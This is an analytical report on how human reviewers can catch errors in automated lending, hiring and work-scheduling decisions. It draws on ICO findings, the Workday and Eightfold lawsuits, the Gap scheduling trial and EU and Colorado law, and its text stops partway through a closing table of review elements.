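The woman who wants €10,000 for a car would repay about €239 a month for four years, at 7% interest. The bank's software averages her income over the last six months. She earned €2,400 in three of those months and €900 in the other three, so the average is €1,650. The software estimates a 12% chance of default and recommends refusing the loan. She also fails the 45% policy rule.

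The officer first checks that the credit file belongs to the applicant, then opens her payslips. They show that she received €900 a month while on parental leave and that her latest pay was €2,400. A letter from her employer confirms that she is back full-time on a permanent contract. The officer also notices a new nursery fee of €100 a month, which is missing from the form. He corrects the income, adds the fee even though it counts against her, and runs the model again.

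| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly net income | €1,650 | €2,400 |
| Rent | €700 | €700 |
| Childcare | not recorded | €100 |
| New loan payment | €239 | €239 |
| Share of income committed | 57% | 43% |
| Estimated chance of default | 12% | 8% |
| Bank's average profit on such a loan | −€200 | €200 |

A colleague who earns no bonus from the loan checks the changes against the documents, and the officer approves the loan. This is an override, but the officer did not have to dispute the model's estimate of how risky such borrowers are.

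If the second score had been 11%, the payslips would have given the officer no further reason to approve the loan, because the new score already reflected them. The officer would have needed another fact, such as savings at a different bank.

If the employer's letter had instead said that she was returning part-time on €1,300 a month, her commitments would have taken 80% of her income. The refusal would then have been right, and the bank should have told her that the reason was her current income and outgoings.

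## What must a reviewer of job applicants see?

To catch a wrongful rejection, a recruiter has to see the rejected applications as well as the shortlist, and know which stage removed them and why. A loan officer can open the file of an applicant the software recommends refusing, but a recruiter who checks a shortlist usually opens only the files of people the software recommends keeping.

### From application to shortlist

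The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, reports evidence the regulator gathered from more than 30 employers. According to its *Key findings* chapter, employers use automated tools mostly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate jobs, where CVs reveal little, and mostly before a candidate has dealt with a person.

The process often starts with eligibility questions, which recruiters call "kill questions". An applicant who answers "no" to "Do you have the right to work in the UK?" goes no further. The ICO does not count this as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate. The legal safeguards for automated decisions therefore do not cover it. A badly worded question can still remove good people. If an employer asks "Do you have a degree in accounting?" but would also accept a professional qualification, applicants with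 only the qualification will answer "no" and be rejected. The employer can prevent this by having somebody who knows the job check the questions before the form goes online.

The software then scores or ranks the remaining applications. It often produces a "fit" score, which rates candidates on traits the recruiter has chosen and weighted, such as adaptability. Some employers add psychometric tests or games that score behaviour. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee jobs and gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements.

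In a recorded or AI-led interview, software collects the candidate's answers and scores a transcript. Some tools also predict a candidate's personality type from the language, tone and content of their speech. The ICO saw no employer using AI to detect emotions from biometric data. The candidates with the best final scores make up the shortlist.

| Stage | What the software does | What a reviewer of its rejections needs to see |
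|---|---|---|
| Eligibility questions | Removes anyone who gives the wrong answer | The wording of the question and the CVs of some people it removed |
| CV scoring or ranking | Scores each application against chosen traits or requirements | The original CV and the criteria that lowered the score |
| Test or game | Scores answers or behaviour | The answers, and any technical fault or disability adjustment |
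| Recorded or AI-led interview | Transcribes and scores the answers | The recording as well as the transcript |
| Shortlist | Passes on the highest scorers | Applications from below the cut-off |

The recording matters because transcription software can make mistakes. If a nurse says she "managed a ward" and the transcript reads "managed award", a recruiter who reads only the transcript may agree with the AI's low rating of her answer.

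Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose that 50 well-qualified people apply, and that each of the four stages before the shortlist wrongly removes 10% of those remaining. About 33 of the 50 get through (50 × 0.9⁴), and a recruiter who checks the shortlist never sees the other 17.

### Thirty good candidates nobody read

A recruiter who reviews only the shortlist learns very little about the rejected applicants. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications, 50 of them from well-qualified people, and software ranks them all. A recruiter reads the top 25 and finds that 20 are well qualified, a much higher share than the one in ten among all applicants. But the other 30 well-qualified people are among the 475 whose applications the recruiter did not open.

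If the employer wanted to find everyone who was well qualified, the software made 35 mistakes. It put 5 people on the list who should not be there and left off 30 who should. A recruiter who reads only the list can correct at most 5 of the 35, so the detection rate cannot exceed about 14%.

If the employer has room for only 25 interviews, at least 25 well-qualified people will miss out even with a perfect tool. The recruiter then needs to know why the software ranked some good candidates above others. Perhaps many of the 30 had taken time off to raise children, or had used a two-column CV that the software could not read properly. The recruiter could not discover either problem by looking only at the top 25.

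The recruiter could read 40 of the 475 rejected applications at random. On average this would turn up two or three well-qualified people (40 × 30/475 ≈ 2.5), with a 7% chance of finding none. The sample would miss most of the well-qualified people, so it is more useful for estimating how many were rejected. If the recruiter finds three, the best estimate is about 36 of the 475, although the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 90. An employer that fills ten similar vacancies with the same tool can pool the samples and get a much better estimate.

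Reading the 40 applications just below the cut-off would probably turn up more good candidates than reading 40 chosen at random from all the rejected ones. But it would miss a CV that the software misread and ranked 460th. An employer with time to read only 40 could take 20 from each group, as long as it uses only the random 20 to estimate how many good candidates it missed.

Without such a sample, an employer can easily overrate its tool. Employers told the ICO that staff stayed longer because automated filtering had selected the "right" candidates. They could observe how long their recruits stayed, but not how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. Banks have the same selective labels problem with refused borrowers.

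The gap can also affect what the software learns. Jobindex, the Danish job portal that Kaya and Bogers studied, trained its recommendation tool on responses from candidates whom recruiters had contacted. The other candidates gave no response, so the tool could not learn from them that it had overlooked someone suitable.

### What employers told the regulator

Some employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions. They said hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and chose by hand who went to the next stage. But according to the *Meaningful human involvement* chapter of the ICO's report, these employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of applicants ranked near the bottom.

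One case study describes a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button to reject those candidates.

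This manager had the training, the access and apparently the authority that the law requires, but did not review the red candidates. The same manager may have made a proper human decision about a green candidate. The ICO therefore wants employers to assess human involvement for each candidate at each stage, and to apply it consistently to everyone within a stage.

The manager behaves this way largely to save time. Spending five minutes on each of 500 applications takes almost 42 hours. Spending five minutes on each of the top 25 and three seconds on each of the other 475 takes about two and a half hours. Employers buy these tools to save that time, and the ICO acknowledges that the tools are designed to reduce human labour.

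Some employers say that no person reviews their rejections. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

The ICO's findings do not show how common the problem is. The ICO looked at employers' procedures rather than at what happened to candidates, so its report contains no count of qualified people who lost a job this way. The employers came forward voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them. Employers that volunteer may well be more careful than average, though nobody has checked whether they are.

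In the announcement that accompanied the report, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO says it also wrote to 16 organisations that it thought were likely to be making automated decisions about candidates, and that they have committed to acting on its recommendations.

The ICO says employers can either arrange meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate, or accept that software is deciding and provide the safeguards the law then requires, such as telling candidates about the automation. Most of the privacy notices the ICO read were too vague to inform candidates of this, partly because the employers did not believe they were automating decisions. Many employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which they could build on.

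The ICO also expects employers to test regularly for biased results. It suggests that they consider monthly reviews and, before buying a tool, ask its developers about their testing. A few employers already reviewed outcomes for bias, but many had not fully assessed whether their process was fair.

The second option seems more realistic for the company with 10,000 applicants, because reading every application for five minutes would take 833 hours, or about 119 seven-hour days. A company that admits its software rejects people, and checks a sample of the rejections for mistakes, may protect candidates better than one that pays a manager to glance at 10,000 coloured labels. But software would still have decided the rejections nobody read, so in Britain the company would still owe those candidates the safeguards.

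### How free should recruiters be to disagree?

Once recruiters can see the rejected applications, an employer has to decide how freely they may depart from the ranking.

There is a good case for limiting this freedom. Kaya and Bogers list earlier studies in which people rated otherwise identical CVs differently depending on whether the name sounded male or female, or white or African American. In the European Commission's experiment, before choosing anyone, half of the professionals said they preferred male applicants. Recruiters also reject good advice. In Dell'Acqua's study, they overrode about 15% of a nearly perfect tool's recommendations. Recruiters who search the rejected applications for promising people may just choose those who remind them of themselves.

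Giving recruiters a fairer list does not always remove gender bias. Kaya and Bogers cite a study in which people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists removed the bias in some professions, but it persisted in others where people had strong preferences.

The best evidence for keeping some freedom comes from Kaya and Bogers' data on real vacancies. On average, recruiters saw the summaries of about 106 CVs per vacancy, opened 24 and contacted 23. The candidates became more gender-balanced at each step. Among people with CVs online, women were 0.65 times as likely as men to have their summary seen on the software's list, 0.74 times as likely to have their CV opened from it, and 0.79 times as likely to be contacted from it.

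Kaya and Bogers conclude that closer scrutiny leads to fairer results. Their conclusion fits the numbers, but recruiters also open the CVs of people who already look suitable, so the women whose summaries they saw may have been better matches than the men.

The recruiters did not remove the imbalance either. Kaya and Bogers compared women and men within each of 87 job categories, and men were more likely to be contacted in 85% of them. These included nursing and childcare, where most of the CVs came from women. The overall ratios are less informative because they compare people across categories, such as nurses with bricklayers.

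Jobindex also restricted what its recruiters could see. In September 2021 it stopped asking new jobseekers for their age and gender, and it removed names and photos from search results. The recruiters were free to ignore the software, but they worked without the details most likely to trigger prejudice. The study is therefore evidence for giving recruiters this freedom while limiting what they see, and does not show how they would use it if they could see photos. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software's bias could come from choices that recruiters made when they still saw names and photos.

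Wrongly adding someone to a shortlist also does less harm than wrongly leaving someone out. If a recruiter adds a candidate the AI was right to reject, the employer loses perhaps an hour on an interview, and the interviewer can still say no. But nobody later in the process can correct the omission of a good candidate. An employer could therefore let recruiters add people fairly freely but require a documented reason for removing anyone. This works only if the shortlist can grow. If it has exactly 25 places, each addition pushes somebody else out, and the recruiter should have to justify both choices.

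### Mobley v. Workday

Two American lawsuits could change who has to answer for a rejection that no person examined. Both target the companies that supply the software.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment system, and all of them turned him down. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, a rejection that arrived in the middle of a weekend night led him to suspect that no person was reading his applications. The timing is weak evidence of this, since an employer can schedule emails that a recruiter approved on Friday.

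Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of *disparate impact*, in which a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday denies the claims and says that its tools look only at job qualifications, that its customers control their own hiring, and that it designs the tools around human oversight.

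In July 2024 Lin also let Mobley argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which could make it liable alongside them. At that stage she had to decide only whether the claim was plausible enough to continue, so Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* overstates the ruling when it says she "held" that Workday was an agent. In June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's objections to the latest version of the complaint. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, she allowed claims under California law even from people who lived and applied for jobs in other states, because they alleged that the screening took place in California.

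In September 2026, the applicants suing Workday asked the court to let them proceed as a class (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to Duane Morris, they argue that Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers, so a court can decide for everyone at once whether the technology discriminates.

Workday opposed this on November 10. A translated Reuters story on Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, reports its argument that the four named applicants have not shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers. Workday also asked Lin to break up a provisional group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. One of the three disputed features compares the skills on a CV with those in the job advertisement, and Workday says most of its customers have never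 used it. Lin is due to hear arguments about the class in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

How employers review applications could affect the outcome of the lawsuit against Workday. According to Hoff (2026), in *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, Workday says its tools did not affect all applicants in the same way. If some employers read every application and others rejected low scorers unread, those differences would seem to help Workday resist a class action, but they would also make it harder for Workday to claim that people always made the decisions.

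If the applicants win on the agency point, suppliers will have a strong reason to check whom their tools reject, and perhaps to make it harder for employers to reject applicants without reading their applications. Employers could remain liable too. But a win alone would not require recruiters to read any rejected application, because a disparate impact claim concerns the results of a selection process. An employer could comply by testing those results and changing the tool.

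### Are applicant scores credit reports?

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another supplier of screening software, in January 2026. They allege that Eightfold compiled reports about them without the disclosures required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the 1970 federal law that governs credit files and background checks. They do not allege bias. According to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), the complaint describes scores from 0 to 5 and alleges that employers often discard lower-ranked candidates before a person looks at them.

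Eightfold disputes this. Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that the company's spokesman denied that it collects data from social media and said it relies on information from candidates and employers. In its request to dismiss the case, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency. In 2024 the federal consumer finance regulator said that such scores were likely to be consumer reports, but it later withdrew that guidance.

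The case began in a California state court and is now in federal court, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* reports that the parties finished their written arguments on July 9 and that the judge cancelled an August hearing to decide from the written filings instead. The judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

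If the scores count as consumer reports, an employer that rejects someone because of a score would have to treat the score like a background check. The employer would need the applicant's permission beforehand and, before the final rejection, would have to provide a copy of the report and a chance to respond. Mondaq points out that employers already do this for the few people who receive a conditional offer, whereas the software scores everyone who applies. The law firm ZwillGen says the supplier might also have to investigate disputed information.

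An employer would still have these duties if it added a reviewer. Bloomberg Government notes that they can apply whether a recruiter, a fixed rule or an AI model makes the decision, as long as the report influences it. The FCRA differs here from European data protection law, whose rules on automated decisions don't apply when a human meaningfully reviews the decision.

The FCRA would let rejected applicants see what the software had recorded about them, so that someone with a misread CV could point out the mistake. It would not require anyone to read all 475 rejected applications either, but the employer would need people to deal with the replies. Mondaq gives the damages as $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so an employer that committed one violation per rejected applicant would owe between $47,500 and $475,000 for a single vacancy.

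### Setting up a screening review

The employer should set specific criteria before anyone sees the ranking. "Strong payroll experience" is too vague. "Two years of running a payroll for at least 50 people, or a payroll qualification and one year" lets a recruiter judge every CV in the same way. Without such criteria, a candidate's score may influence the standard the recruiter applies. A recruiter may excuse the candidate ranked third for having only 18 months' experience, then agree that the candidate ranked 300th, who also has 18 months, was rightly rejected.

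The recruiter should then read a random sample of rejections from every stage, including the eligibility questions. It helps to mix these with shortlisted applications and hide the scores, so that the recruiter judges each one without knowing what the software recommended. Names and photos can stay hidden too.

A sampled application that meets the criteria should lead to a search for others like it. Suppose the recruiter finds a well-qualified person whose two-column CV the software misread. Twelve of the 30 missed candidates may have used the same layout, and the employer can find them by rescoring every CV with that layout. If it reconsidered only the person in the sample, the other 11 would miss out because the random sample didn't include them.

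Equal treatment within a stage means that recruiters read the same material for every candidate and judge it by the same criteria. They can spend longer on a difficult application, but they should not read one person's answers but only another person's colour code. If an employer with 500 applicants can spare only ten hours, its recruiters can read 120 applications at five minutes each. The employer should then tell the other 380 applicants that software made the decision about them.

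## What does a reviewer of work schedules miss?

Unlike a recruiter who reads only a shortlist, a shop manager who reviews a draft rota sees all 25 workers it affects, along with any gaps in cover. But a manager who approves one week at a time can miss harm that builds up for one worker over many weeks.

### From sales forecast to rota

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial at Gap, the American clothing chain, and explains how retailers build a rota. To plan week 20, a company starts with the same store's sales or customer numbers in week 20 of the previous year. Software then adjusts the figure for business trends, the weather and similar factors. Staff may be able to correct the forecast. In Workday's scheduling product, for example, they can apply multipliers for a season or an event before pressing the button that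 turns the forecast into a staffing plan.

The software then converts expected sales into hours of work. If a shop expects 90 customers between noon and one o'clock, and an assistant can serve 15 an hour, the shop needs six assistants. At Gap, head office gave each store a weekly budget of hours based largely on the sales forecast.

Next, the software assigns people to shifts. In a simplified version of the calculation, *x*ᵢₛ is 1 if worker *i* gets shift *s* and 0 if not, and *c*ᵢₛ is the wage cost of that shift. The program searches for the rota with the lowest total cost,

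Σ *c*ᵢₛ*x*ᵢₛ

subject to some conditions. Each hour must have enough staff, and nobody may work outside their stated availability or above their maximum hours.

Many rotas can meet these conditions at the same cost. Suppose two workers on the same wage have 46 hours between them. Giving one 34 hours and the other 12 costs as much as giving each 23, so the formula ranks the two splits equally. An employer could add a penalty of, say, €1 for each hour above or below a worker's usual 23. This would add €22 to the uneven split, and the program would select the even one.

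According to Williams and colleagues, retail scheduling software typically gives full-time staff their hours first and spreads the rest across part-timers, who are usually available for more hours than they get. Williams and colleagues also write that the software doesn't account for the hidden costs of unstable schedules.

The manager then edits the draft. At Gap, many managers changed it by hand because the software did not account for differences in skill. They could not copy one week's shifts into the next, so reusing a good schedule took a lot of work. They also had to stay within the budget, and one manager described emails to the whole district that highlighted over-budget stores in red. A manager in that position has much more reason to check the store's total hours than to check whether one assistant's hours have halved.

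The rota may still change after the manager publishes it. In ordinary weeks at the Gap stores, 46% of shifts began or ended at least 15 minutes earlier or later than published. Workers initiated some of these changes.

### Eight full rotas and four short weeks

Consider an invented shop assistant over eight weeks.

| Week | Shifts covered | Her hours | Her average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 34 | 34.0 |
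| 2 | All | 18 | 26.0 |
| 3 | All | 30 | 27.3 |
| 4 | All | 12 | 23.5 |
| 5 | All | 28 | 24.4 |
| 6 | All | 16 | 23.0 |
| 7 | All | 32 | 24.3 |
| 8 | All | 14 | 23.0 |

Every rota was fully staffed, so the manager who approved them had no gaps to fix. The assistant averaged 23 hours a week but worked fewer than 20 in four of the eight weeks. To notice this, the manager would have needed to see her hours for each week, or a count of the weeks below 20. Adding her average to the manager's screen would not have helped, because it never fell below 23.

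At €13 an hour she earned €2,392 in total. If she needs €260 a week, that is enough for all eight weeks, but in week 4 she earned only €156. She could get by if she saved from the longer weeks. Arranging childcare for 34 hours one week and 18 the next is harder, as is finding a second employer who will work around those hours.

Suppose a colleague with the same skills and availability worked 12, 28, 16, 34, 18, 30, 14 and 32 hours. Together they worked 46 hours every week. If the shifts could be divided evenly, the manager could have given each of them 23 hours a week without changing the cover or the wage bill.

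Real schedules follow a similar pattern. Williams and colleagues plotted the weekly hours of 21 part-time staff at one Gap store over about six months. The group's average stayed fairly stable, but individuals' hours varied widely. By the end of the trial, the standard deviation of a worker's weekly scheduled hours was nearly 7 hours in stores that kept their usual practices. The invented assistant's is about 8 hours, but she works more hours than most of Gap's part-timers did. Their report also cites a representative 2016 survey in which 80% of American hourly workers said their weekly hours fluctuated, by an average of 38% of their usual hours.

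Asking staff whether their hours are steady may not reveal how much they vary. In Gap's survey at the end of the trial, 69% agreed that they generally had the same number of hours each week and 70% that they generally worked the same days. The company's records showed much less consistency, with only about a 3 in 13 chance of being on the rota for exactly the same days. Only about half of the staff answered the survey, and they may have had steadier schedules than the others. Still, a manager who wants to know how someone's hours have varied should check the records as well as ask.

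A manager who reviews each week's rota separately can also miss the harm of too little rest between the last shift of one week and the first shift of the next. If a shop assistant closes late on Sunday and opens early on Monday, both rotas can look reasonable. UNC Kenan-Flagler, an American business school, describes Starbucks baristas who, several years ago, had to close a store at night and open it the next morning within five hours.

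### Sleep, stress and family life

The sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett run the Shift Project, which surveys hourly workers in American shops and restaurants. In the project's *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, 64% of workers whose employers had cancelled shifts reported psychological distress, compared with less than half of the others. Three-quarters of the sample rated their sleep as fair or poor, and those with unpredictable schedules slept worse. In the 2019 journal version, Schneider and Harknett link unstable schedules to distress largely through conflict between work and family life, and less through money problems.

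These are comparisons between workers with different schedules, so the schedules may not explain the whole gap. For example, an employer that cancels shifts may also have worse managers, and a distressed worker may be more likely to remember the cancellations.

The Gap trial is better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers changed the schedules in some stores and not others. Before the changes, 47% of staff said their schedule interfered with their sleep, and 51% had experienced at least moderate food insecurity in the previous month, according to Evidence for Action, a research programme that summarised the health findings. The Center for WorkLife Law, whose director led the study, reports that the changes improved sleep quality by 6–8%. Evidence for Action's *Counting the Drawer, or Counting Sheep?* adds that they reduced stress among parents and people with a second job. However,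 workers rated their own sleep, and they almost certainly knew which group their store was in, because the researchers had launched the changes at a staff meeting.

### What steadier schedules did for the shops

The Gap trial tested whether shops need unstable hours to be profitable, which a manager might believe even after accepting all this. It ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. Nineteen stores adopted new scheduling practices and nine did not. The researchers assigned 25 stores at random, but the other three had already tried the practices and stayed in the group of 19.

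All 28 stores were supposed to publish rotas two weeks ahead and had stopped putting people on call for shifts that might be cancelled. The 19 stores also tried to

- start and end shifts at standard times;
- give each worker similar days and times every week;
- offer a core group of part-timers at least 20 hours a week, without a firm guarantee;
- let staff swap shifts through an app;
- add staff at busy times, in the 13 stores where an analysis suggested this would raise sales.

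Gap did not change its scheduling software for the trial, and the software's draft schedules kept conflicting with the new practices. Managers overrode part or all of the draft more often than not to follow those practices. The steadier hours therefore came from the managers' review.

Schedules became only modestly steadier. In the best quarter, the probability that a worker's shifts fell at the same time of day was 66%, compared with 62% in the other stores. Members of the core group worked at least 20 hours in 76% of the weeks after joining it, up from 56% before. But the group had only 77 members, and the average worker's hours did not rise.

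The business results were much larger than one would expect from these changes. Williams and colleagues report that median sales rose by 7%. The safer figures to quote come from *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), the later, peer-reviewed account of the same trial, which compared stores by trial group regardless of how well each had followed the new practices. It found that sales rose by 3.3% while hours of labour fell by 1.8%, so sales per hour rose by 5.1%.

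Twenty-eight stores is a small sample, and the 19 stores changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from steadier hours. Some may have come from the extra staff at busy times. But experienced staff became less likely to leave, which Williams and colleagues think helped sales. The trial is good evidence that a shop can make its schedules somewhat steadier without losing money, and weaker evidence that steadiness itself brings in 5% more per hour.

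The trial also shows how little a store manager controls. Week-to-week changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the variation in a store's weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed deliveries, promotions and executives' visits after schedules had been published. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another got four days' notice of a visit and had to add 100 to 150 hours of work. Store managers cannot prevent these changes by reviewing schedules better, but head office could by settling its plans earlier.

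### Overrides that help the shop

Managers may also know better than the software how many people a shop needs. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022), in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, studied store managers who could override an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. The summary of Kwon's 2024 dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, which includes a version of this work, describes how managers can make a store more productive by overriding the tool, but gives no figure for the gain. The research was still a working paper in 2026, according to the references in *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*.

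This supports letting managers change the draft, but it does not show that they protect workers. Suppose a manager expects a quiet Tuesday and removes a six-hour shift. Sales per hour go up, and an assistant who was already short of hours loses another €78. An employer that judged overrides only by productivity would count this change as a success.

One chapter of Kwon's dissertation, on laws that require more predictable schedules, also suggests that flexible scheduling may be an important source of productivity, so stability may not always be good for business. This need not contradict the Gap trial, because a shop can vary its total staffing with demand and still keep most people's hours fairly even. The two assistants with 46 hours between them, for example, could have had fairly even hours. But if total hours rise and fall sharply, some employees' hours must change too.

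### When a bad rota leads to a worse one

Schedules can also change the data that software uses to make the next schedule. An assistant who gets 12 hours in week 4 may take a second job on Saturdays. She then tells the shop she is no longer free on Saturdays, so the software, which uses availability to schedule staff, can assign her fewer shifts. Her manager sees that she has asked for less work, but not that the earlier schedule led her to do so.

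Lateness can have the same effect. Another chapter of Kwon's dissertation finds that inconsistent schedules can increase lateness and absence. If the software gives people with poor attendance fewer or less popular shifts, it penalizes an assistant for lateness that her erratic schedule caused.

Performance measures are a third route. Suppose any competent assistant sells €200 an hour on Saturdays and €80 on Tuesdays. Two equally good assistants each work 20 hours:

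| | Saturday hours | Tuesday hours | Average sales per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 12 | 8 | €152 |
| Second assistant | 4 | 16 | €104 |

Suppose two sales assistants are equally good at the job, but the first looks 46% better because she works more Saturdays, when the shop is busiest. If the software gives the best sellers the busiest shifts, she will get still more Saturdays, and the gap will widen although neither has become better or worse at the job. The employer can avoid this by comparing each assistant's sales with what others sell on the same shift, which would show that the two are equal.

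Delivery platforms have used scores like this to decide who gets work. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company owned by Glovo, €2.6 million. Riders with higher scores could book their hours before the others. The authority found that the system penalised riders who turned down orders or accepted them too slowly, and favoured those who delivered the most. A rider with a low score was left with the hours others did not want, and probably had fewer chances to deliver enough orders to raise the score.

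The authority also found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to its riders or ensured that its results were accurate. The company had given riders no way to give their side, contest decisions that cut them off from work or have a person intervene. No manager confirmed the bookings. A reviewer who only checked whether Friday evening had enough riders would have missed the problem, because the favoured riders had filled the slots.

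Medical appointments have a similar problem. Clinics lose time when patients don't turn up, so some use software to predict who will miss an appointment and book two such patients into one slot. Suppose a clinic pairs patients who each have a predicted 50% chance of coming. If a woman always comes but her data resembles that of people who don't, the other patient will also be there on about half of her visits, and one of them will have to wait.

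In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani and colleagues studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. They showed that combining predictions of missed appointments with software that fills the clinic's day efficiently would make Black patients wait longer. Long waits may put people off coming back, which would make the next predictions worse. A receptionist who confirmed the day's list would see a well-used clinic. They also found that adding the racial gap in waiting times to the software's objective could remove the gap at no significant extra cost. This is the same kind of remedy as charging the rota software €1 for each hour it departs from someone's usual week.

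### Where the law stops

Few laws on automated decisions clearly cover an ordinary rota. The EU's AI Act, for instance, probably does not class a rota program as high-risk if it uses only availability and a sales forecast.

Colorado's bill, as introduced, listed "routine scheduling" among the decisions it did not cover, and the General Assembly kept those words in the final act. The exclusion may be narrower than it sounds, because it applies to low-stakes or routine decisions that "do not materially influence" matters such as selection, compensation or access to an opportunity, and gives routine scheduling as an example.

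An employer could read this to mean that routine scheduling never has a material influence. A worker could reply that the exclusion covers scheduling only when it does not materially affect her pay, and that a cut from 34 hours a week to 18 reduces her weekly pay by 47%. The worker's reading seems to fit the wording better, because the condition comes before the examples. The employer could still argue that her compensation is her hourly rate, which has not changed, or that each weekly rota is a routine decision regardless of the combined effect of all eight. The act does not deal with either argument.

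Even if she won, the act's remedies would not help her much. The employer would have up to 30 days to explain the decision, and by then she could have worked four more weekly rotas. She could ask the employer to correct a wrongly recorded absence, but the act does not require an employer to correct a score.

Predictable-scheduling laws regulate the schedule itself, whether a person or a program wrote it. San Francisco's law, which took effect in October 2015, applies to chain retailers. As Williams and colleagues summarise it, employers must give two weeks' notice of schedules and pay extra for later changes. They must also give workers a good-faith estimate of their schedule and offer extra hours to current part-timers before hiring new staff.

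These rules would have helped the assistant to plan, and she might have gained hours that would otherwise have gone to a new recruit. But her hours could have varied just as much if her employer had published all eight rotas on time and never changed them, and an estimate of 23 hours a week would have been right on average. Researchers also found that individuals' hours varied widely at Gap, where stores were already giving two weeks' notice.

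The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to requiring someone to look for cumulative harm. It covers people who work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery riders, and member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how individual decisions made or supported by its automated systems affect people's working conditions and equal treatment, and it must involve workers' representatives. The staff who carry out the evaluation need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for using that authority. If they find a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use.

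The directive also gives workers the right to an explanation of automated decisions and to human review of important ones. Only a person may suspend or close an account. These protections go well beyond checking that every slot has a rider. But with two years between evaluations, a rider could receive about a hundred poor weekly allocations before the next one.

The directive's main limit is its scope. It covers a rider whose app allocates hours by score, but generally not a supermarket cashier whose employer uses similar software for its rotas. Article 22 of the GDPR is unlikely to help the cashier if a manager meaningfully reviews each rota. A manager might meet that standard by considering one week's rota carefully, without noticing the other seven weeks' rotas.

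### Reviewing a rota

A manager needs each worker's recent history beside the draft. Eight weeks would have been enough to show the assistant's problem. The history should show the hours people actually worked as well as those on the published rota, because so many shifts change after publication. It should also include the last shift of the previous rota, so that the manager notices when someone closes on Sunday night and opens on Monday morning.

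The manager also needs to know what each worker has asked for. Gap's managers generally avoided scheduling people at times they had said they were unavailable, but this gave staff control only over when they did not work. A useful record would add the minimum and maximum hours a worker wants, and fixed commitments such as classes or childcare. Otherwise the manager can't tell a short week that a worker requested from one that leaves them without enough money.

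In this invented draft for week 9, the first worker is the assistant from the earlier example:

| Worker | Hours in the draft | Weeks below 20 in the last eight | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 15 | 4 | At least 20 hours |
| Colleague | 31 | 0 | At least 20 hours |
| Student | 16 | 8 | No more than 16 hours |

The student has had the most short weeks, but wanted them. The assistant needs more hours, and the budget is fixed, so the extra hours have to come from someone else. If the manager moves one six-hour shift from the colleague to the assistant, the assistant gets 21 hours and the colleague still has 25.

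The manager should also compare workers over a longer period, perhaps once a quarter. The comparison should include weekend and late shifts as well as total hours, and show whether part-timers, parents or members of one ethnic group keep getting the worst shifts or hours. Managers' own changes need the same check. At Gap, part-timers who got the informal promise of 20 hours were older and had worked there longer than the others, though they were no more likely to be white or male. In their first analyses, the researchers found no sign that colleagues had lost hours as a result, but colleagues might lose hours in a shop with a tighter budget.

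Finally, staff need time to object before the rota is published. The manager could show them the draft on Monday, take objections until Wednesday and publish on Friday, two weeks before the first shift. A worker can then point out an exam, or a fifth short week, that the manager has overlooked. Once the rota is out, staff arrange childcare and other jobs around it, so giving one of them a better week may spoil someone else's plans.

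## What must every review step include?

Review steps in lending, hiring and scheduling need the same nine elements to catch mistakes, even though the mistakes differ. The table lists the elements in the order they apply to a case. The evidence for them is uneven, and most of it comes from experiments outside these three fields.

| Element | Failure it prevents | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
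| A rule for which cases go to a person | Errors that no reviewer ever sees | Certain in principle, but nobody knows the best rule |
| A suitable reviewer who can change the outcome | Agreement because the reviewer cannot disagree, or gains by agreeing | Good on bonuses, otherwise mostly argument |
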